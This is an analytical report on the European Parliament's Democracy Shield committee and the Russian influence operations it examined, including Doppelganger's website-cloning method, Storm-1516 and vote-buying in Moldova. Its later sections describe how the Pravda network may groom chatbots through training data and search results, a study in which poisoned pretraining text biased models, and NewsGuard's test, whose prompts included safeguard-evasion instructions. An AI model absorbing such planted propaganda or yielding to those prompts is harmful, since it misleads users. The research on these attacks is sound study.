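# The European Parliament's Democracy Shield committee and Russian influence operations

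## What is the Democracy Shield committee, and what can it do?

The Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield (EUDS) is a temporary committee of the European Parliament, the directly elected assembly of the European Union. Parliament set it up in December 2024 to study how foreign states interfere in European democracy and how the EU should respond. Russia has been its main concern. Its members heard evidence on operations such as Doppelganger, which spreads articles through copies of real news sites, and on Russian interference in Moldova's votes. On 15 September 2026 the full Parliament adopted the committee's report.

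The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, has led work against foreign manipulation of public debate since 2015, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made that work more urgent. But until 8 October 2024, the EU had no sanctions regime aimed specifically at foreign interference and disinformation. In its founding decision, *Setting up a special committee on the European Democracy Shield* (2024), Parliament complained that this gap let states running such campaigns safely assume they would face no consequences.

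Members of the European Parliament approved the committee on 18 December 2024 by 441 votes to 178, with 34 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on the European Democracy Shield* (2024). The committee's 33 members were also divided when they elected a chair at their first meeting on 3 February 2025. Twenty-five voted for Nathalie Loiseau, a French member of the liberal group Renew Europe, and eight for António Tânger Corrêa, a Portuguese member of the nationalist Patriots for Europe group. Agence Europe's *Nathalie Loiseau elected chair of European Parliament's special committee* reports that Tânger Corrêa attributed his defeat to "pure and simple political exclusion". The four vice-chairs came from the centre-left (two), the centre-right and the conservative ECR group, which left the Patriots without a post. Tomas Tobé, a Swedish member of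 the centre-right European People's Party, became rapporteur, the member who drafts the report and steers it through the votes.

### One name, two things

The committee scrutinises the European Democracy Shield, a plan by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed a "shield" in July 2024, and the Commission published the plan with the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs on 12 November 2025. *The European Democracy Shield* (Bentzen, 2026), a short overview for members of Parliament, sorts the plan's contents under four headings: a new European Centre for Democratic Resilience; the integrity of online information; elections and media; and the resilience of citizens. The Commission wants all of it running by 2027. Member states would join the Centre voluntarily.

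Parliament founded its committee almost eleven months before the Commission's plan existed, so for most of its first year the committee had no plan to examine. It used the time to make suggestions. On 29 April 2025 Tobé presented a working document that proposed, among other things, a European centre to combat foreign information manipulation, and on 10 September von der Leyen announced the Centre for Democratic Resilience. The European Parliament's *European Democracy Shield (EDS)*, a running record of the file, lists both dates.

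Parliament had already asked for something like this twice before Tobé did. The committee has two predecessors, the special committees on foreign interference known as INGE and INGE 2 (or ING2). Parliament created the first in June 2020, initially for twelve months. Their work led to resolutions on 9 March 2022 and 1 June 2023. Bentzen notes that in both, members called for a European centre for information integrity where governments and EU bodies could share what they knew. The present committee's job includes following up on those two reports. Some of its recommendations are therefore several years old, and the Commission has had plenty of time to consider them.

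People often confuse Parliament's committee with the Commission's plan. In September 2026, Parliament adopted the committee's findings and recommendations, many of them calls for the Commission to go further, but the Luxembourg daily Tageblatt captioned its photograph of the vote as a majority in favour of a democracy shield for the EU (Tageblatt's *Die EU will sich vor ausländischer Einflussnahme schützen* (2026)). A few days before the vote, a rumour that the Shield could be used to undo a French presidential election had spread far enough for Euronews to fact-check it in *No, the EU Democracy Shield won't overturn the French election outcome* (2026).

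### What Parliament asked the committee to do

The core of the committee's mandate is to review existing and planned EU law for "loopholes, gaps and overlaps" that someone could exploit to interfere in democratic processes. Parliament listed fifteen areas to examine, including cooperation between police and intelligence services, media literacy, foreign ownership of infrastructure, physical sabotage, sanctions, and the effect of very large online platforms on elections. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the main law on that last area, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections.

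Beyond the legal review, the committee is to propose remedies, assess how well the Commission and the External Action Service are doing, and maintain contact with partners in Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and the Western Balkans. Parliament also told it "to counter" information campaigns by hostile states and manipulated narratives from Russia. These last two tasks look out of place, because a parliamentary committee can hold a hearing about a network of fake accounts, but nothing in the decision equips it to take one down.

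Parliament stated in the decision, before the committee had heard any witnesses, that Moscow had for years been running a disinformation campaign "of an unparalleled malice and magnitude". Members therefore took Russian interference in European politics as settled and used the hearings to look for weak spots in the EU's defences. This is normal for a parliament, but it means that a claim about Russia in the committee's texts is not necessarily a finding from the committee's own investigation.

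### What it cannot do

A special committee is the lighter of Parliament's two instruments for investigating an issue. Under what is now Rule 213 of its Rules of Procedure, Parliament may create one at any time, on any subject, on a proposal from its president and the leaders of the political groups. The other instrument is a committee of inquiry, which a quarter of all members can request. It examines alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration in applying it.

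Under Rule 215 (European Parliament, 2025), a committee of inquiry can invite witnesses, hear officials, request documents and ask national authorities for help, and Parliament's president makes the formal requests on its behalf. These powers are fairly weak. The president may invite witnesses to testify under oath, but if they decline, the committee makes a formal note of the refusal. According to *Parliament's committees of inquiry and special committees* (Poptcheva, 2016), national parliaments often have quasi-judicial tools for their inquiries, but the European Parliament does not.

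Special committees work in much the same way, with hearings, invited experts and requests for information, but Poptcheva states that they have no formal powers to back these up. The Democracy Shield committee can ask a platform, a minister or an intelligence service to speak to it, but it cannot legally compel them to do so.

Parliament could hardly have chosen the stronger form, a committee of inquiry, for this subject. Committees of inquiry deal with failures to apply EU law, and they may not investigate the actions of authorities in non-EU countries. One could perhaps have examined whether the Commission was failing to enforce the DSA, but not what the Kremlin and its contractors were doing. The special committee can examine the whole subject, but it cannot force anybody to speak about it.

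The committee's witnesses were officials, researchers, fact-checkers and company representatives who came voluntarily. Their testimony may be excellent, and some of them had done the original investigations, but the committee had no power to seize server logs or bank records to check it. The guest lists and minutes of public meetings are open, but Parliament required the committee to meet behind closed doors for confidential material and gave every witness the right to testify in private. The committee may use confidential documents only to draw up its final report, and outside readers cannot always tell what evidence supports a firm statement in that report.

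The committee also cannot make law. In the EU, the Commission normally has to propose a law before Parliament and the member governments can pass it. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a power that *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (Mańko, 2024) calls an indirect initiative. After three months, Parliament can invite the Commission to explain its plans in plenary. A 2024 reform also created temporary legislative committees, which handle bills on matters that cut across more than three standing committees. The Democracy Shield committee is not one of these, and it cannot deliver a formal opinion on a bill that another committee is handling. It produces an own-initiative report. Once the plenary adopts the report, it becomes Parliament's position and the standing committees are supposed to take it into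 account, but the Commission is free to ignore it.

The committee still has some influence, and commissioners attend its meetings. Michael McGrath, the commissioner in charge of the Shield, was on the agenda in April 2025 and again in February 2026, when the topic was how the new Centre would work. Parliament also votes on the EU budget, which gives its wishes about a new agency some weight. But the committee's influence comes from publicity and persuasion, and it cannot block a website or annul an election.

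### What counts as interference

The committee often uses the EU term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which means coordinated, manipulative activity by foreign actors in public debate. Whether something counts as FIMI depends more on the actors' conduct than on whether their claims are false.

If a Russian contractor copies a German newspaper's website, publishes an article there under the paper's logo and has several hundred fake accounts share the link, that is foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). It is FIMI even if every sentence in the article is true, because the contractor is deceiving readers about who is speaking and how many people agree. If a retired teacher in Lyon writes on Facebook, under her own name, that sanctions have hurt France more than they have hurt Russia, that isn't FIMI, even if she is wrong, because she is giving her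 honest opinion. Her post still isn't FIMI if she got the idea from a cloned website, although the operation that put it in front of her is.

The definition is harder to apply when people inside the EU are involved. Parliament asked the committee to look at foreign campaigns that work "through domestic Union actors and organisations", and separately at "home-grown" threats and at interference by actors based in the Union. A European influencer whom Moscow pays to repeat a line is part of an operation, while one who repeats it out of conviction is taking part in politics. Their posts can look identical, and usually only an intelligence service or a leak will reveal whether Moscow paid for or directed them. In the founding decision, Parliament used the term FIMI without defining it and acknowledged that there was no "common definition and understanding" of foreign interference.

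A hybrid threat is hostile action short of open war that combines means such as disinformation, cyberattacks, sabotage and covert funding. Parliament's list of examples includes deepfakes, economic coercion, secret payments to political campaigns, the cultivation of friendly elites and migration flows that a state deliberately creates. It also includes FIMI, which is therefore one kind of hybrid threat among several. The wider term is meant to capture the combination. Suppose that in the week before an election, hackers take down the electoral authority's website, couriers bring cash to a friendly party, and fake accounts claim that the count is rigged. The police might treat these as three unrelated cases, but someone looking for a hybrid threat would ask whether one sponsor is behind them all.

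### The calendar

Parliament gave the committee twelve months from its first meeting and wanted a final report by January 2026. On 9 September 2025 Parliament extended the mandate by six months, to 3 August 2026, without any objections, according to Agence Europe's *Mandate of European Parliament's special committee on 'European Democracy Shield' extended* (2025). In January 2026 the committee was only starting on Tobé's draft, and members then tabled 1,655 amendments to it. On 28 April 2026 Parliament added another six months, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs extend special committee on 'European Democracy Shield' for six months* (2026).

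Counted from 3 August, the second extension takes the mandate to 3 February 2027, two years after the first meeting and several months after the committee's report. What happens after that seems undecided. Parliament could extend the mandate again, since the rule on special committees requires only that it do so before the term ends and sets no limit on the number of extensions. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, wants to make the committee permanent (EESC's *The European Democracy Shield*). Helmut Brandstätter, who speaks for the liberals on the committee, promised on the day of the plenary vote to "continue oversight of the Commission's work", in a statement from Renew Europe (2026), but did not say which body would do it.

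These sessions bear most directly on Russian operations. Their subjects come from Parliament's *Hearings* page and the committee's own page, *Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield*. The sessions of 25 February and 17 March 2026 were exchanges of views at ordinary meetings, and the others are hearings.

- 22 April 2025 (probable date): Russia's hybrid threats and attacks in Europe, and how to counter them
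- 20 May 2025: interference through online platforms and the manipulation of their algorithms
- 3 June 2025: enforcement of the EU's digital rules and political advertising
- June or July 2025: covert funding and the financial networks behind interference
- 17 July 2025: generative AI and democracy
- 1 December 2025: foreign threats to strategic infrastructure
- 25 February 2026: Russian interference ahead of Armenia's elections
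- 17 March 2026: democratic resilience, security and defence, with members of Moldova's parliament
- 18 March 2026: democracy and elections in the AI era, jointly with two standing committees

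## What did the committee hear about Doppelganger and about interference in Moldova?

The committee spent the afternoon of 22 April 2025 on Russia, in a four-hour meeting according to the European Parliament's *Draft agenda* (2025). Nathalie Loiseau, the chair, said the EU was "at war, even a hybrid war, with Russia". Agence Europe's *NGOs and researchers call on EU to have ambition and credible resources* reports that Alliance4Europe, an NGO that tracks influence operations, then described some of Moscow's methods. It named Doppelganger and Storm-1516, an operation that spreads staged or fabricated stories, and pointed to the recent German election. It also described people sabotaging cars in the EU so that environmental activists would be blamed.

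Later evidence supports the story about the cars in Germany, where vandals filled the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars with expanding foam and left stickers reading "Be greener!". *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, May 2026) includes leaked chats in which one user proudly forwards press coverage of the vandalism. A spreadsheet in the leak identifies the recipient as Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in Russia's presidential administration.

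Christo Grozev, a Bulgarian journalist who has investigated Russian intelligence for over a decade, described seven kinds of attack, including sabotage, GPS jamming and the use of migration and gas supplies as weapons. "Hybrid war is both ideology and industry in Russia," he told the committee, according to BTA's *Christo Grozev in EUDS Committee Hearing*. The idea of an industry helps explain Doppelganger. According to Novinite's *Christo Grozev* (2025), he said that intelligence services, oligarchs and state companies often compete for resources, which can make their campaigns disjointed. He also said that Russia pays saboteurs it recruits through Telegram $250 to $10,000 a job.

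Grozev has a personal stake in the subject. *Europe's Other Battlefields* (Sikora, Savoia and Schafer, 2026) recounts how a spy ring working for Russian intelligence followed him around Europe, broke into his family's home and discussed kidnapping him. In 2025, British courts convicted six Bulgarians over the ring's activities. Grozev told members that his assessment rested on "direct, verifiable evidence from our own investigations".

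Many members agreed that the threat was real. Some from Patriots for Europe instead accused the European Commission of disinformation and of wanting to standardise thinking. António Tânger Corrêa, the group's defeated candidate for chair, brought up the dispute over EU funding for NGOs and said "it's not just the Russians who are spreading disinformation". He is right, but that doesn't weaken the evidence about Russia. His point about money deserves more attention, because Alliance4Europe was asking the EU for a credible budget to build a "new defence ecosystem", in which groups like it would presumably have a place. The evidence on Doppelganger, at least, doesn't depend on NGOs, because it also comes from Meta, a French state agency, the FBI and two leaks of internal files.

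### How Doppelganger works

Doppelganger's operators pass off pro-Russian articles as the work of newspapers that readers trust. *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs one such story from July 2022.

It began with a poll on a copy of the website of RBC Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, which asked visitors whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. The real RBC warned its readers about the fake on 11 July. Eleven days later, an article and a video on a copy of the German tabloid Bild's website claimed that 68% of Ukrainian respondents wanted to live in Russia, and that this left their government in a weak position. A copy of Der Spiegel's website carried similar coverage. The 68% figure is not credible. Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics foundation, examined the code of similar polls on another fake Bild site and found that the operators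 had written in the results before anyone voted, with percentages that added up to 95.

To get a story like this in front of German readers, the operators go through six steps.

1. They buy a lookalike domain. The fake Bild's address ended in ".pics" where the real one ends in ".de". More than 1,500 such endings are on sale, so a publisher can't realistically buy them all. Alaphilippe and colleagues listed 56 fake domains by late September 2022.
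2. They copy the newspaper's page design. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, explained in Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*, that they plant a single story and leave the other links pointing to the real newspaper.
3. They add the article, sometimes with a video under the same stolen logo. The early ones were often badly written or badly translated.
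4. They hide it. Only the exact link opens the fake article, while most other visitors land on the genuine site. Software also checks where visitors are. At one stage, people outside Germany who followed a link meant for Germans got "Old Sultan", a Grimm fairy tale.
5. They post throwaway links that redirect to the article, because platforms block the fake domains once they know about them. Correctiv's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) describes a company registered at a London virtual-office address that, according to Qurium, was home to hundreds of the campaign's domains.
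6. They push the links through fake accounts and paid advertisements. On Facebook they created pages in bulk, used many of them for one advertisement and then abandoned them. On X, one group of accounts publishes posts and another amplifies them, a division of labour that CeMAS (2024), a German research organisation, also describes.

Some of the pages and profiles were crude. One set of Facebook pages had names that were all synonyms for "beautiful", and one set of profiles all belonged to women called Odette who supposedly worked for Netflix. Meta ran the advertisements anyway. Most had no political label, so Meta did not keep them in its public archive.

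### Who runs it, and what governments have done

The German outlets T-Online and Süddeutsche Zeitung, both of which the operators had impersonated, uncovered parts of the network in August 2022. A month later, Qurium and EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels NGO, named it Doppelganger. They had good clues that the operation was Russian. The operators had bought some domains through a Russian registrar, their video files carried Russian project names, and one computer's clock was set to a time zone that covers Irkutsk in Siberia. But Alaphilippe and colleagues declined to name a culprit and wouldn't rule out a false flag.

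There is now very little doubt about who ran Doppelganger. Meta blamed two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, in December 2022, and Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, confirmed this in June 2023, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022). In September 2024 the US Justice Department released an affidavit in which an FBI agent testified that the Social Design Agency worked under the "direction and control" of Russia's presidential administration. That month, European newspapers began publishing stories based on about 3,000 leaked files, which record direct meetings between the company and Kremlin officials.

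The EU sanctioned seven people and five organisations in July 2023, more than a year before it had a regime dedicated to foreign interference. The United States followed in March 2024 and Britain in October 2024. In October 2023, after a ruling at the World Intellectual Property Organization, France recovered a web address that imitated its foreign ministry's. A US operation in September 2024 took down some of the cloned news sites.

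None of it stopped the operators. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) counted more than 123,000 clicks in the EU on the campaign's Meta advertisements after the July 2023 sanctions, worth about $338,000 to Meta. EU DisinfoLab (2024) wrote that by May 2024 defenders had been able to "wound but not kill" the operation. It has since spread to the social network Bluesky, according to Alliance4Europe's *The Masquerade Continues*, and DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) found its infrastructure still running this year.

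The methods have changed too. Five days before the April hearing, Alliance4Europe published *Illegal Doppelganger Operation* (Nazari, Voltsichina and Kryvenko, 2025), a report on 279 posts aimed at Poland's presidential election. The operators posed as Polish citizens, wrote their own text and linked to 43 genuine articles from 13 Polish publications rather than to cloned sites. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the articles, but the posts still count as FIMI.

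When the researchers reported the posts, X had already removed 54 of the accounts, after leaving them up for more than a month. A fault in the reporting form prevented the researchers from flagging another 130. X rejected the remaining 95 reports, saying the content was not subject to removal under the Digital Services Act.

### How many people it reaches

The figures for Doppelganger's audience range from alarming to trivial, mainly because they measure different things. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found 3,826 pages of pro-Russian propaganda that reached 38 million users between August 2023 and March 2024, meaning that the material appeared on their screens (Euronews, 2024). Bavaria's intelligence service counted clicks instead. On two of Doppelganger's servers, it found 828,842 clicks between May 2023 and July 2024, spread over 7,983 campaigns, or about 104 per campaign. The total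 is probably higher, since two servers are unlikely to cover the whole operation, but that doesn't easily explain the low average.

The Polish posts had a similar problem. X's data showed 1.5 million views and 256,549 shares, but Nazari and colleagues knew the shares were fake. They could identify only a handful of real Poles who had interacted with the posts.

Rid argues that the work continues regardless because the Social Design Agency's most important audience is the client in the Kremlin that pays for it. One of the agency's spreadsheets listed 163 press reports about its own activities, and the first sentence of a promotional video for the presidential administration mentioned the name Doppelganger, which Western investigators had invented. On this view, exposure is part of what the agency sells. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, reached a compatible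 conclusion from the same leak: outsiders have overestimated the campaign's impact, and the agency has used countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. By this logic, a European Parliament hearing that mentions Doppelganger by name would also be worth reporting to the client.

Nazari and colleagues concede that the Polish operation's reach was contained, but reply that a post can spread widely at any moment if somebody famous shares it. This happened to Operation Overload, another Russian campaign, after Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. promoted its material. An analyst at Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that advises EU and NATO governments, told Laine and colleagues that the effects may take years to become visible, but this is hard to test and would justify almost any level of alarm. The first argument is stronger, because posts do sometimes spread this way and nobody can predict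 it from average clicks.

We can also infer little from the low click counts about what these people have moved on to. In September 2025, a group of men left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The leaked files contain an internal report on the operation, although it isn't clear whether the agency or the presidential administration wrote it. The report claims worldwide coverage, this time accurately, because real newspapers reported on a real attack. Pamment, who thinks outsiders overrated the cloned websites, sees "a pattern of reckless escalation" in the new documents.

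### Storm-1516

Doppelganger's operators usually put a trusted name on fairly ordinary propaganda, while those behind Storm-1516 invent a scandal and get influencers and fake outlets to spread it. In one example, a video made to look like a news report claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had bought his mother a $3.2 million flat in Dubai. Viginum attributed at least 77 operations to Storm-1516 in a report in May 2025, shortly after the committee's hearing (EU DisinfoLab, 2025).

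How closely the two operations are connected is less certain. In an archive last updated in July 2025, EU DisinfoLab advised caution about claims that one centre coordinates all of these campaigns. The 2026 leak makes central oversight more plausible. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links the Dubai story to the Social Design Agency. The research group gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, argues that a separate Storm-1516 team wrote some of the leaked campaign reports, which Zakharova then shared in the chats. The group also believes that Russian military intelligence was involved in Storm-1516, though it calls the exact role unclear. It cites a US Treasury statement that a military intelligence unit had funded and guided the building of a network of 100 websites. The group believes John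 Mark Dougan, who ran fake news sites for Storm-1516 until late 2024, was almost certainly one of the people who received this support. The new leak provides less evidence of military intelligence's involvement, because the link there depends on a guess about who one pseudonymous user is.

Since 2025 Storm-1516's operators have mostly built a throwaway website for each story, with exceptions for the German and Moldovan elections. Gnidaproject counted 100 fake news sites for the German election and at least 175 for the Moldovan one, although Moldova has about a thirtieth of Germany's population.

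### Moldova's votes

Moldova lies between Romania and Ukraine and is a candidate for EU membership. On 20 October 2024 its voters approved writing that goal into the constitution by a margin of about 10,500 votes, with 50.35% in favour according to the electoral commission. On 3 November the pro-European president, Maia Sandu, won a second term with 55% in a run-off against Alexandr Stoianoglo. European Newsroom reported that the EU accused Russia of "unprecedented" meddling in the votes on Stoianoglo's behalf. On 28 September 2025 Sandu's party won the parliamentary election with just over 50% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats.

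The most serious allegations concern vote-buying and illegal party funding. Ilan Shor is a fugitive Moldovan businessman based in Moscow. A Moldovan court sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison for his part in a billion-dollar bank fraud. In October 2024 Moldova's police chief accused Shor's network of paying more than 130,000 people to vote against the EU and for the network's preferred candidates, and said $15 million had arrived in September alone. Shor denied wrongdoing. In August 2025 a court in Chisinau sentenced Evghenia Gutul, an ally of Shor and the governor of the autonomous region of Gagauzia, to seven years for channelling illegal funds from Russia to Shor's party.

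The police figure is an allegation about how many people were paid. It doesn't measure how many votes changed, since people could take the money and still vote as they liked. But it is about twelve times the referendum margin, and nothing in the Doppelganger click data is on a comparable scale.

Moldovans also received money to post. Before the 2025 election, organisers of a network linked to Shor offered an undercover BBC reporter about $170 a month to publish propaganda on TikTok and Facebook. The recruits were real Moldovans using their own voices, unlike the Odettes, so a platform looking for fake accounts would have trouble catching them. Other operators circulated fake videos and articles that accused Sandu of corruption.

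Press reports of the April 2025 hearing include little of this. Grozev told members that Russia had interfered in Moldova much as it had in Germany, where he said over 700 fake accounts had promoted the far-right AfD and attacked a Christian Democrat candidate. He also cited a study that mapped more than 190 Kremlin-linked websites, with Moldova among the targets. BTA's long account of his testimony has one sentence on Moldova's elections and nothing on Shor or vote buying.

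The committee discussed Moldova again on 17 March 2026, almost six months after the country's parliamentary election, in an exchange of views with Moldovan members of parliament. The European Parliament announced it as a joint session with the Committee on Security and Defence, titled "Strengthening Democratic Resilience, Security and Defence". Moldova's politicians had by then defended three national votes in a row against interference, and were probably better placed than anyone in Brussels to say which defences had worked.

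### The session on Armenia

The committee started earlier with Armenia, scheduling its session for 25 February 2026, more than three months before the June parliamentary election. The EU's diplomatic service and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, were to explain how Russian interference there differed from what the Kremlin does elsewhere.

The files that Laine and colleagues published in May suggest that the Social Design Agency planned to work through a news site for Armenians living in Russia, because it thought voters who also hold Russian citizenship could decide the result. It wanted the site to turn them against Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, who has moved the country towards Europe and the United States. In early May the site published a gloomy horoscope for him, much like one in the leaked files.

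Other parts of the plan resembled the interference in Moldova. Sandu had faced invented corruption stories, and Pashinyan faced a claim that he had bought a luxury villa in Marseille, which gnidaproject attributes to Storm-1516. An internal report claims over ten million views for the villa story, but that figure comes from people reporting their own success to a client. Western officials also warned of illicit money flowing into the Armenian campaign.

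## What evidence was there that these operations use generative AI, and how strong is it?

The committee heard that generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, was making Russia's campaigns cheaper and more convincing. This covers three claims: operators make their material with AI, AI helps them run fake accounts, and they can change what chatbots such as ChatGPT answer by publishing in bulk. Investigators have documented AI-made content well, but there is much less public evidence that AI helps run the accounts. The claim about chatbots is partly true, though the committee's rapporteur stated it more confidently than the evidence allowed.

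### What witnesses told the committee

Nina Jankowicz runs the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation. On 22 April 2025 she listed generative AI, deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people), chatbots and hundreds of thousands of automated accounts among Russia's methods, according to Agence Europe. She also said Russia was publishing in minority languages such as Basque to reach more people.

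The committee devoted a hearing to the subject on 17 July 2025. The European Parliament's announcement, *Generative AI and Democracy* (2025), took it as given that the technology had "significantly expanded the capabilities of malicious actors". Eight people spoke, including the linguist Emily Bender and Rasťo Kužel of the group MEMO 98.

Christoph Winter, who directs the legal research group LawAI, was mostly worried about the future. He warned that AI agents, systems that act on the internet by themselves, could soon run manipulation campaigns and hack electoral systems at the same time (*Christoph Winter's remarks to the European Parliament on AI Agents and Democracy*, Winter, 2025). Victoire Rio, of the non-profit What To Fix, was more concerned with how social media already worked. She told members that platforms now pay billions of euros a year to people who post, with no oversight,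 and that companies openly sell automation software and racks of phones for running fake accounts in Europe (What To Fix's *The social media environment is no longer what it was*, 2025). She thought generative AI made these problems worse, but wanted the EU to look at the money and the automation too.

Alexis Prokopiev of Make.org, a civic technology organisation, said AI-generated content was having a growing impact on elections, but he also wanted public money for AI tools that detect disinformation (Make.org's *European Democracy Shield*). The three speakers described different problems, so they didn't really contradict each other. Winter's transcript doesn't mention Russia. The material Rio supplied on Russian state media concerned payments that Meta may have made to RT and Sputnik.

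On 18 March 2026 the committee held a joint hearing with the committees on civil liberties and constitutional affairs. The programme, the European Parliament's *Democracy and Elections in the AI Era* (2026), allotted 15 minutes for three experts from the European Partnership for Democracy, the CyberPeace Institute and International IDEA to speak, followed by an hour of questions. Each expert therefore had five minutes, which is enough time to give an opinion and a recommendation but hardly enough to present an investigation.

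### Content made with AI

The best evidence in Parliament's own publications is in *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025), a briefing for members published after the July hearing. It reports that, according to the French agency Viginum, Storm-1516 targets European leaders and their staff with deepfakes. Operation Overload impersonated more than 80 organisations in the first three months of 2025, in some cases by manipulating the voices of their staff.

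In 2023 a deepfake video showed Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, supporting a pro-Russian party. Before the September 2025 election, fact-checkers from the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network, found dozens of TikTok accounts in Moldova that posted almost only AI-generated material. Their posts included claims that the EU was attacking the Orthodox religion and that the election would be cancelled. Bentzen links the accounts to Matryoshka, another Russian network.

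The evidence for Doppelganger is less clear. Its best-known tactic, copying a newspaper's website, doesn't need generative AI, but AI is useful for writing and translating large numbers of articles. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) list automatic translation among the basic tasks for which malicious actors routinely use AI, citing reports by Google and OpenAI. They think such mundane uses may do more damage than the ones that make headlines.

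None of this evidence shows how much of Russia's output is AI-made. In August 2025, a record 10% of the observatory's fact-checking articles concerned AI, but that figure depends on what fact-checkers choose to check. According to Bentzen, "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing tools, were still more common than deepfakes in elections around the world in 2024.

Evidence about the effect on voters is much weaker. Winter told members about a fake recording of a Slovak candidate that circulated 48 hours before the polls opened in 2023, too late for fact-checkers but in time to reach thousands of voters. He didn't attribute it to Russia, and its reach doesn't show that it changed any votes. *A shield against democracy*, published by MCC Brussels, a think tank hostile to the Commission's plan, argues that the AI threat to elections is "asserted rather than proved". That is a fair criticism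 of claims about election results, but operators clearly use AI to make fakes.

### AI and fake accounts

Jankowicz's figure of hundreds of thousands of automated accounts is uncertain. She said the accounts had long been dormant and became active again during elections to republish content. But she described to Canada's parliament a "sleeper agent network" on X of just over 1,100 likely automated accounts (openparliament.ca). In Brussels, she may have been talking about a different, larger set of accounts, or the reporter may have misheard her. Either way, an account that only republishes other people's posts can run on a simple script without generative AI.

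Doppelganger's first campaigns also show how little AI this work requires. Its operators were already creating Facebook pages in bulk in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Rio's phone racks and automation software are useful with or without a language model.

The Moldovan TikTok accounts come closest to supporting the claim, but the fact-checkers established only that AI had made the videos. A person could still have opened the accounts and uploaded everything. AI agents could take over much of this work, as Winter warned, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell.

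### The Pravda network

The third claim mostly concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that automatically republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It is not connected to the older site Pravda.ru. Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and traced its administration to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The sites only translate and repost material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, using addresses that look local or topical, such as Denmark.news-pravda.com. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counted about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, including roughly 70 aimed at Europe. The American Sunlight Project estimated that they published 3.6 million articles a year.

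Hardly anybody reads them. One of the English-language sites had an average of 955 visitors a month, while RT's website had an estimated 14.4 million visits. The network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average. Jankowicz's organisation concluded that the intended audience might be machines, and called the tactic LLM grooming: publishing material in bulk so that chatbots absorb it in training or retrieve it when they search the web. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind a chatbot.)

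The American Sunlight Project wrote only that the Pravda network "appears to be set up" to flood language models, in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Goran Georgiev, an analyst at the Center for the Study of Democracy, likewise called the manipulation "suspected" in the subtitle of *Manufacturing Pravda* (Georgiev, 2025). John Mark Dougan, who had run fake news sites for Storm-1516, was more direct, telling a round table in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is good evidence that people in these circles have had the idea, but Dougan is not known to run the Pravda network. Rid's more mundane explanation for Doppelganger, that the client is the audience that matters, may also account for the empty websites.

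### Two routes into a chatbot

Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. If a false story appears often enough in that text, the model may learn it and repeat it later without looking anything up. Removing the story from the model is difficult and may require retraining it.

The other route is live search. When someone asks about recent news, many chatbots query a search engine and base their answer on some of the results. An operator then only needs a page to rank highly for that question, and the Pravda sites use search engine optimisation, techniques for raising a page in the results, to do this. Removing the page from the search engine's results solves the problem until the same story appears at another address.

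Propaganda planted online could in principle influence chatbots through their training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planting text on web pages and found that a small share would survive the filters developers use to clean their data. They also trained small models on text favouring one company over a competitor, and the models became biased towards that company. About 40% of this effect remained in the smallest model after fine-tuning (the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant), but under 15% remained in a model eleven times larger. Graf and colleagues didn't study the Pravda network, and commercial chatbots are far bigger than any model they trained.

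Propaganda can also enter training data indirectly. Bentzen describes an investigation by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab and CheckFirst, which found that links to Pravda sites were increasing rapidly in Wikipedia, a major source of training text. Developers can remove the sites from their data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this for one model, partly because NewsGuard had found that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time.

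### NewsGuard's test

Tomas Tobé, the committee's rapporteur, relied on the same finding. In his working document of 29 April 2025 he stated as fact that the Pravda network had infiltrated language models, and NewsGuard was his only source.

NewsGuard had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, its analysts wrote one neutral question, one question that assumed the claim was true, and one prompt designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. When asked why Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons, although he had never banned it.

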